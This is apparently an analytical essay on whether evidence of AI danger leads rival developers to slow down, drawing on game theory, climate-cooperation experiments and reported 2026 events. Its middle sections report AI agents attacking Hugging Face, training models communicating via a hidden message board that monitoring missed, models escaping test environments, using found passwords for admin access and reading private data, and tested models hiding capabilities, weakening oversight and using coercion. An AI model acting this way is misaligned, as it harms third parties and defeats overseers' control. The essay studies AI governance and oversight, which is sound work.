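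Two convinced developers can also race if each is sure that the other is a sceptic. With a trust threshold of 3%, each would have to put the chance that the other is convinced below 3%. Weaker evidence raises the threshold and makes this mistake easier. If the risks were 60% for a lone racer and 70% for two, the threshold would be 31%, and two convinced developers who each saw only a one in four chance that the other was convinced would both race. A public demonstration is worth more than two private briefings because each developer also learns that the other has seen it.

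Even modest evidence of danger can sometimes slow the race. In the earlier example of spreading doubt, a finding that raised everyone's estimate of the danger by one percentage point could have kept most developers from racing, as long as everyone knew that the others' estimates had risen too.

A developer that discovers the danger first has a good reason to publish. If it keeps quiet, its sceptical rival races and the developer's payoff is 5, whereas convincing the rival lets both slow down and raises that payoff to 47.5. The rival will want to check the evidence, since a developer could raise a false alarm to get ahead.

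### Experiments with a shared catastrophe

Economists have tested whether the fear of a common disaster makes people cooperate, mostly with climate change in mind. In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, groups of six played ten rounds. Each person started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each round. If the fund fell short of €120, everyone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing their remaining money. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that most groups failed, and that only about half succeeded even when the risk was 90%.

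According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, people contributed more when the risk was high, but most groups fell just short of the total needed and so got no protection from what they had contributed.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked which kind of uncertainty undermines cooperation. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could give the group up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip given earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever gave it. But if the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. A student could give an equal share of the 150, which was 15 chips, for €6.

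Before giving anything, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. Others knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), for the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or for both.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips given | Students who gave less than they pledged |
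|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 | 2% |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 | 2% |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 | 75% |

Cooperation broke down when students didn't know the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. Those who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips on average, but then gave about half of that.

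If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional €1 chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. The chip also earns each student €0.05, so the buyer gets €0.20 for €1 while the group as a whole gets €2, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. But if everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the other nine students are giving 15 chips each, a student who gives 14 instead of 15 saves €1 and loses €15.

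By the same reasoning, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with narrower ranges. When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, four of the ten groups gave enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it was between 140 and 160, all ten groups failed, and the share of students who kept their pledges fell from 80% to 55%.

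Knowing the threshold also made the students trust each other more. In the 2012 questionnaires, they said the others had a strong incentive to keep their word. Evidence of danger might likewise help AI developers trust rivals whose motives they doubt, as long as they believe those rivals see the same danger.

If the loss is large enough, players should be able to cooperate even without knowing where the threshold is. In the formula that gives 15.8 chips, raising the loss from €15 to €95 would make full cooperation an equilibrium even with a threshold between 100 and 200. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test a loss that large. The formula gives some hope if developers fear human extinction, but less if they think only about profits, because a company can't lose more than everything it has.

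### How far the comparison with AI holds

Suppose AI becomes disastrous at some level of capability, and two evenly matched developers are racing for a prize worth 100, so each expects 50. Each step forward raises a developer's chance of winning by three percentage points, which is worth about 3. If the dangerous level is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 100 steps, one step adds a 1% risk of disaster and lowers the developer's expected payoff by about 0.5. Both developers therefore take the step. After ten steps each, neither has gained on the other, and they have run a 10% risk of disaster. But if both knew that the dangerous level was somewhere in the next ten steps, each step would add a risk of at least 10% and lower the expected payoff by about 5, so both would stop.

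On this reasoning, a test that shows roughly *where* models become uncontrollable should do more for cooperation than another test showing how terrible the result would be. It is also much harder to design. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty did the most harm when players knew neither the threshold nor how likely each possible value was, which is the position AI developers are in. Groups did better when members showed early on that they were willing to pay a fair share.

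Cooperation is easier in the climate games than in an AI race. The student who contributes least saves money but wins no further prize, and others can make up the shortfall by giving more. A cautious AI developer can't cancel out a reckless one in that way. The students were also playing for small sums, with no shareholders or generals to answer to, so we can't infer much about AI companies from their exact success rates.

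The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, which does include a race and a prize, is less encouraging. Its players were about as reckless at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, although in theory they should have behaved differently. Of the four simple strategies in the model, only those that begin with an unsafe move are equilibria at 60%, while the only equilibrium at 90% is to begin safely and then copy the opponent. Tests of the players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. But players who started unsafely tended to continue that way, which suggests that a warning may work better before a race is under way.

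But the danger in that game fell on each player separately, so one player's fear did not make the other safer. None of these experiments combines a prize for winning with a disaster that harms everyone, which is the combination that matters for AI.

### When danger looks like power

An AI that can break into computer networks on its own is frightening, but a military might also want one. Evidence that an AI is dangerous can therefore also show rivals why it is worth building. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States sped up its own space program.

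A bigger prize doesn't change any choice in the base example, because it multiplies every payoff by the same amount. It can change the choice of a developer that also counts the disaster itself as a loss, such as the one that values disaster at −120 and stayed out of the race even when its rival was racing. If a demonstration persuades that developer that the prize is worth 200 instead of 100, it expects −40 from staying out and −32 from racing, so it races.

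A demonstration of danger may also persuade a developer that finishing first would be decisive. If a lone racer is certain to win, racing alone is the better choice until the danger reaches 52.5%, up from 41%. Suppose a test raises the sceptic's estimate of the danger from 30% to 50%, but also convinces it that the first developer to finish will win everything. The sceptic still races, because 50% is below the new limit. At a danger of 80%, racing alone would be worth only 20, so the sceptic would not race even if it expected the winner to take everything.

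The effect on the race depends partly on what kind of danger the evidence shows. A model that carries out a devastating cyberattack on command is a weapon, but one that attacks targets nobody chose is much less attractive because its owner can't be sure of controlling it. Real incidents may show both dangers at once, and a government that is confident in its own engineers could see the power as permanent and the lack of control as a fault they can fix.

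### Explaining the evidence away

Developers can also accept that a test was genuine but deny that it matters. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, points out that models in staged tests have hidden their capabilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion under pressure. Musheno doesn't consider this evidence that released models are malicious, but does think it makes the problem urgent. A developer that wants to keep racing can quote the point about malice and leave out the urgency.

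The developer should still be careful, because wrongly racing would hurt it more than wrongly slowing. Suppose the rival is slowing, and the developer isn't sure whether the danger from a lone racer is 30% or 80%. If it slows and the danger was 30%, it gets 47.5 instead of 56, a loss of 8.5. If it races and the danger was 80%, it ends up 31.5 worse off than if it had slowed. Slowing is therefore better if the developer sees more than about a 21% chance that the alarming evidence is right.

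A sceptic could think the evidence is probably wrong and still have good reason to slow down. This doesn't help with a sceptic that gives the evidence no credit at all. It also doesn't help if the rival is still racing, because racing would then be the better response under either estimate.

### Warnings that come too late

The most convincing evidence may arrive when little time is left to use it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) note that the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it.

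An experiment tested warnings with 240 people in groups of six. Each group had ten rounds to raise enough money to avoid a catastrophe, which would take 90% of whatever its members had left. Some groups knew they needed $120. The rest were told only that the amount needed was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What groups knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
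|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 after the warning | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 after the warning | $124 | 61% |

The vague warning had no measurable effect. Contributions jumped after the precise one, so groups can change course mid-game. But with only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. Groups that got the precise warning could have guaranteed avoiding the catastrophe by giving $132, or $22 per player, but only two of the ten did.

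An AI developer that gets a late warning may be worse off than these players, because slowing down may no longer remove most of the danger. If dangerous models are already in use, or thieves have copied their weights, the risk could be 70% even if both developers slow down. As shown above, that is enough to turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The same evidence might have led both developers to slow down if it had come a year earlier.

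Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries should not rely on natural consequences to enforce cooperation. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. A country that would lose more from these restrictions than it gains by staying out will want to join, as long as the others do. Governments could similarly agree on a limit for AI training runs and cut off the chip supply of anyone who exceeded it. Because they would choose the limit themselves, everyone would know where it was. Without the penalty, though, the limit would be like the targets that the students proposed and then ignored.

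### Which evidence changes the incentives more?

The table compares the base example with the previous section's safety method, which every developer can use, and with the two more dangerous cases.

| | Base example | Safer for everyone | More dangerous | More dangerous still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if both slow | 5% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Risk if one races | 50% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Risk if both race | 60% | 15% | 90% | 95% |
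| Payoff if both slow | 47.5 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Payoff from racing alone | 40 | 72 | 16 | 16 |
| Payoff from slowing alone | 10 | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Payoff if both race | 20 | 42.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Trust threshold | 57% | None (always race) | 3% | 0% (always slow) |

With these numbers, the safety method shifts the incentives more than the danger evidence does, but towards racing. If the rival slows, racing is initially 7.5 worse than slowing. The safety method makes it 22.5 better, while the danger evidence makes it 31.5 worse in the more dangerous cases.

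Evidence of danger is therefore the better way to get a slowdown, if both developers believe it and think slowing would remove most of the risk. The case for it is strongest when it also shows roughly where the danger begins. The evidence helps most with developers that already prefer to slow but don't trust each other. With a sceptic, it has to raise their estimate of the danger from a lone racer above 41% before trust makes any difference, or above 52.5% if they think the first to finish takes everything.

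If the developers will race no matter what they learn, the safety method is far more useful than proof of danger, because a warning that nobody acts on does not reduce the risk.

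## Did the incidents of 2026 make rival developers slow down?

In 2026, AI models broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, and their developers held back models, paused training and postponed a large training run. If evidence of danger works as it does in the examples above, the incidents should have made every developer more willing to slow down and less worried about what its rivals would do. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work several times, but neither described a pause as a response to one by the other, and outsiders mostly had to rely on each company's own account of what it had stopped.

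### Promises that depend on rivals

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was still committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what its competitors did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It made this commitment in September 2023 and dropped it in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026.

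Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blames a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

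Anthropic still lists safeguards that it expects to adopt whatever other developers do. It also made further commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A player in an assurance game would make this kind of conditional commitment.

But the reasoning behind the change also makes a joint slowdown harder to reach. In the base example, a second racer adds to the danger, whereas Anthropic thinks a careful company may reduce it by staying in the race. Suppose a joint race therefore carries a 45% risk instead of 60%, and nothing else changes. Racing against a racing rival is then worth 27.5 instead of 20, so a developer that slows alone loses 17.5 instead of 10. Its trust threshold rises from 57% to 70%.

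The old promise might have encouraged rivals to slow down too, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a firm gains by binding itself to a slower pace. But Anthropic could cancel the promise by rewriting its own document, and it did so after about two and a half years. Rivals now have good reason to trust similar promises from any company less.

On 4 June, Anthropic described in *When AI builds itself* what would make it slow down. The essay warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It imagines systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had really slowed, and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to overtake them. With those systems in place, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided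 that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the passage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic thought a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions.

This closely fits the definition of an assurance game. But "we expect" is a forecast, and nobody had built the systems for checking, so the statement committed Anthropic to nothing in June. The blog Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival would always refuse.

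Anthropic had also filed confidential papers for a share sale the week before its warning, and some observers wondered whether the warning was meant to stir up interest (Fortune, 2026). None of this shows that Anthropic was insincere, but it could have made the same statement even if it were, so a rival couldn't learn much from the statement.

Anthropic was also holding back a model on its own at the time. In April it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos back from February to June. If so, this may have been the restraint that set a developer back the most that year, and it came before the summer's worst incident.

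It contradicts the February policy less than it seems to. If the main worry is that customers will use a model to attack computer networks, one developer can prevent that by itself by keeping the model from them, at least until a rival sells something similar. The developer can still use the model for its own research.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei compared the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, for months models in training at OpenAI had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and OpenAI detected this only after the attack. Rivals may find this more worrying than the attack itself. Any company can set up a test badly, but months of unnoticed communication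 suggest that ordinary monitoring can miss a great deal.

Amodei acknowledged that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He was more worried that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast depends on a judgement about how fast capabilities will grow, so a sceptic could reject it while accepting the well-established facts of the July attack.

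Anthropic later disclosed that four of its own models had reached live computer systems outside the company, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* says the models escaped their test environments, but by Anthropic's account, an error during tests with a partner had left the environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to somebody else's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed a person's private data. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

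Britain's AI Security Institute also found problems in its own tests in late July. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. Evidence like this makes it harder to treat the attack on Hugging Face as the result of one company's carelessness.

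OpenAI paused some training after the attack, and Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Both companies were responding directly to what had gone wrong. A careful company with no competitors would have done the same, so these steps are weak evidence of how the developers respond to each other.

Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They were asking for the *means* to slow down, and their signatures did not bind their employers. By thezvi's account, the letter started a debate that the revelations about the attack then changed.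 So the attack probably strengthened an existing demand for a slowdown.

### The September agreement and its critics

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei said he wanted a slower pace partly because of the attack and partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He attributed the faster progress mainly to developers using AI to build the next generation of AI.

Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about future dangers. By 2026, the models could deceive and cheat well enough to be worth studying. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. In the base example, slowing is worthwhile only if it removes enough of the danger. Amodei's argument addresses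 how much it would remove, but he doesn't put a number on it.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. He also supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. Musk backed a slower pace too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined it.

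OpenAI also followed Anthropic in promising to let in embedded evaluators, though thezvi complains that neither company has given them the full access it promised. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer matching another, but OpenAI matched a way of checking on developers and did not promise to go slower if Anthropic did.

Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told CNBC. That is fair, since Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training, and the company must have trained Opus 5.5 before he published the essay. Still, the two companies agreed on the need to slow down and then released new models on the same morning. The theory predicts this behavior from hunters who don't trust each other, but players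 in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so the September agreement doesn't show which game the companies are in.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. He told the companies to police themselves without waiting for permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that distrusts its own model can hold it back without consulting its competitors, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. When competitors agree to go slower, their customers may be harmed even if the motive is good. Another critic, Ed Dowd, expected the common standards to burden open-source rivals.

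Self-policing should work best when a bad model mainly hurts the company that sells it. It works less well when a disaster would hurt everyone, because a careful company puts itself at a disadvantage and is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Whether Zuckerberg is right therefore depends largely on which kind of harm is more likely.

President Trump dismissed the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". If he is right that only winning matters, the race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer would keep racing even with proof that its rival had stopped. Changing his mind would mean convincing him that coming first matters less, or that racing is more dangerous, than he thinks.

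He has some reason to worry about China. Freedom Bunker reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, scores only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index of model performance. On that measure, the United States could lose its lead almost at once if it slowed down and China did not. But a single index is weak evidence of the gap between two countries, and other estimates put that gap at six months or more.

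David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. That conclusion doesn't follow if other companies would build the technology anyway. The objection is stronger if Anthropic's success makes those companies move faster, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

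Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without waiting for its rivals to stop first. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links the pause to an incident in which an internal model got past security safeguards and onto the internet. After the pause, OpenAI called for common standards so that companies that take longer to secure their systems don't lose out to faster competitors. Anthropic decided some time before 26 October to delay its own training run. OpenAI's pause may have influenced that decision, but Amodei didn't give it as a reason.

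### A delay during a speed-up

Anthropic first disclosed the delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. It said it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. It listed this among the risks of buying its shares and warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, NDTV reports.

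Its shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced what appears to be the same delay. He now said it would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that the time would go to alignment as well as security. According to WPXI, he said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to make future models more capable.

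In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. On this reading, Anthropic's business plan also centred on using AI to improve AI, and the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. If thezvi is right, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone, and five weeks later presented a delay that it had decided on alone. The two positions can be consistent if the delay does Anthropic little harm.

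Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying the training run will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects the 14-day rule to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic follows it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research.

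Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things. A company that starts a training run six weeks late may lose its place at the front for a while, even though the delay sets the industry as a whole back by only a few days.

Anthropic had also been getting faster. METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's central estimate, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches. METR thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate.

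A rough calculation shows how little a six-week delay can do against such a speed-up. Suppose Anthropic had stopped *all* progress for six weeks, instead of just one training run. At twice the earlier pace, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to. At the bottom of METR's range, it would make about 1.15 times as much. (METR's review ended before the run's original start date, so it can't show what the delay itself did to Anthropic's pace.)

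Google showed no sign of slowing either. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. The site is openly hostile to Amodei's proposals, and the count suits its argument that Google was not slowing down. Even if the count is right, it is weak evidence about Google's pace, because a model released in November reflects earlier work. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, after it had decided to delay the next one.

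A company can also release less while still racing in private. Freedom Bunker reports claims from people familiar with internal debates that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than any they sell. If so, rivals can see the companies' restraint but not their progress. Fudenberg and Koh describe this problem in cases where firms hide their models before deployment.

### Could a rival confirm the pauses?

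OpenAI and Anthropic did not make any of these pauses conditional on what rivals did, and no rival is known to have responded with a matching pause. The table shows what prompted each pause and what outsiders could find out about it.

| Restraint | What prompted it | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | That it was not on general sale, but not how Anthropic used it |
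| OpenAI pauses some training after July | The attack on Hugging Face | The attack, but not the extent of the pause |
| Anthropic suspends some cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training | Its models' access to outside systems | Little beyond Anthropic's own account |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models in September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
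| Anthropic postpones pretraining from November to January | Protection against theft and, in the later account, alignment | That it told investors about a delay, but not the original date |

Outsiders could confirm the danger more easily than they could confirm that OpenAI held back afterwards. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, and METR published an investigation of how the agents behaved. No outside group has published a comparable report on what OpenAI switched off, or for how long.

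Anthropic's delay drew the sharpest criticism on this point. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see when pretraining began. Anthropic alone would decide when its security and alignment were good enough. Another critic, quoted by Freedom Bunker, accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting the failure as moral restraint.

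The prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay for the sake of the essay. Anthropic wrote it a month before the essay, for readers who would see a delay as bad news, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal trouble. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic did reschedule something. The run may still have been going to be late anyway, for instance because the company needed more time to prepare it. METR's researchers were inside Anthropic in the weeks before the filing and might have been able to confirm the original date, but their review was about the speed of progress.

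A rival would also want to know whether Anthropic lost anything by the delay, since a company that makes a sacrifice is more likely to mean what it says. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The essay may not have caused the rise, because the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy them. But investors evidently weren't alarmed. If careless companies could also announce a six-week delay without losing money, the announcement is a poor way to tell careful companies from careless ones.

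### Fear, liability, security and share sales

OpenAI's two pauses are the easiest to explain. Each followed a failure in the company's own systems, which very probably caused it. Fear of liability may also have contributed. California did not sue until November, but OpenAI could have expected legal trouble as soon as its agents attacked another company.

These pauses show that an accident can make the responsible developer stop for a while. A joint slowdown also requires each developer to respond to dangers at other companies. Anthropic's postponed training run is the best candidate for such a response. The company says no incident caused the delay, and Amodei had said in September that the attack on a different company had helped change his mind about the pace.

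This pause also has the most competing explanations. Anthropic told investors that its purpose was to stop thieves from copying its models, which a company would want even if it had no fear of losing control of them. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and a serious accident just before the sale could have been very expensive. Its prospectus warned that a catastrophic incident might cause more damage than the company could insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

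Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Anthropic was mainly afraid of its models and that it was mainly protecting its business. If a company afraid of its models would have delayed the run with 80% probability, and one protecting its business with 60%, then learning of the delay raises the probability that Anthropic was mainly afraid from 50% to only 57%. To learn more, the observer would need to see a decision where the two motives would have led to different choices.

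If Anthropic postponed the run again in January because it still wasn't satisfied with the model's alignment, the delay would be much harder to explain as protection against theft or preparation for the stock market. The share sale is over, and a longer delay would hurt Anthropic more than the first six weeks did, particularly if Google kept releasing models. A rival would learn little if the run started on time, because a frightened company that had used the six weeks well would start on time too.

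## Would the checks that developers now propose be enough?

Someone stationed inside Anthropic could see whether its postponed training run has started, but an outsider can't. Since September, the companies that want a slower pace have proposed this kind of check and several others. How much a check helps a rival depends on what evidence it produces, who sees it, how a developer could game the check, and what happens to a developer that fails.

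### Embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Altman also promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

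Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, unlike banks, which can't choose their supervisors. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, but admits that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. A rival might doubt that Accenture would risk such a partnership by reporting that Anthropic had cheated.

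METR has the best access of any outside evaluator so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees with office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its designs because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can black out passages in a few narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what the passages contained. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

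METR is well placed to find out whether a large training run has begun, which would be restraint evidence. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among the things the company can't share publicly, so METR might know the answer but be unable to publish the details. Anthropic could solve this by agreeing in advance that METR may publish a bare yes or no.

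OpenAI's programme is much narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months. Transluce, which reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests, will stay for six weeks, and METR will study a single training run. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they talk to.

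The American broadcaster NPR reports that if other OpenAI employees approach Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

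thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. A rival could therefore read all their reports and learn a lot about OpenAI's models, but not whether OpenAI had slowed down.

A developer could game embedded evaluation by keeping work away from the evaluators, who might not notice. They might also miss work that nobody meant to hide. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they needed six days over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

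Evaluators also have a reason to go easy on developers. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Such caution can make a check too weak. In an earlier example, a developer that was 40% sure its rival was slowing needed a check that caught half of all racers. If evaluators discovered 80% of racers but clearly reported only 60% of those, they would catch 48%, just under the half required.

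Reports may also arrive late. The principles that OpenAI published for assessors in September allow time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but it would give a rival less time to respond to a secret training run.

An unfavorable evaluation report has no automatic consequences. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September, includes independent evaluation as one of four measures but doesn't specify how evaluations should work. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Those conditions would make the reports more trustworthy, but they wouldn't ensure that anyone acts on them.

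### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. To measure it, testers give a model text that it hasn't seen in training. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The usual score is the log of perplexity, the average of

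−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would score 0.

The scores below are from Free Press Journal. The probabilities are the geometric averages they imply, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What the model could newly do |
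|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in steps |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solve long-standing open problems in mathematics |

Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could help produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He proposes a series of limits. Developers would promise not to cross the first until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's chain of thought.

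A shared limit would give developers a known threshold, which helped the students in the climate experiments cooperate. But companies would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which rivals don't have. Hindustan Times notes that companies also divide text into tokens differently. If another company's model divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens, it would score 0.84 instead of 0.76 even if it predicted the code equally well. Scoring per character would fix the token problem. An outside evaluator could also test every company's models on the same secret text, though that text might still resemble one company's training data more than another's.

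Developers who cheat on a test usually do it by training the model on the answers. Under a limit on model capabilities, they would want a worse score, so they might hand over an early version of the model. The evaluator would have to confirm that it was testing the version the company was using.

A developer could also get around the limit without breaking it. Perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining, so a developer that reached the limit could stop pretraining and put all its computing power into reinforcement learning. Its perplexity score would barely change, even if its model became much more dangerous. Pachocki suggests using other measurements too, and they would have to detect these later improvements.

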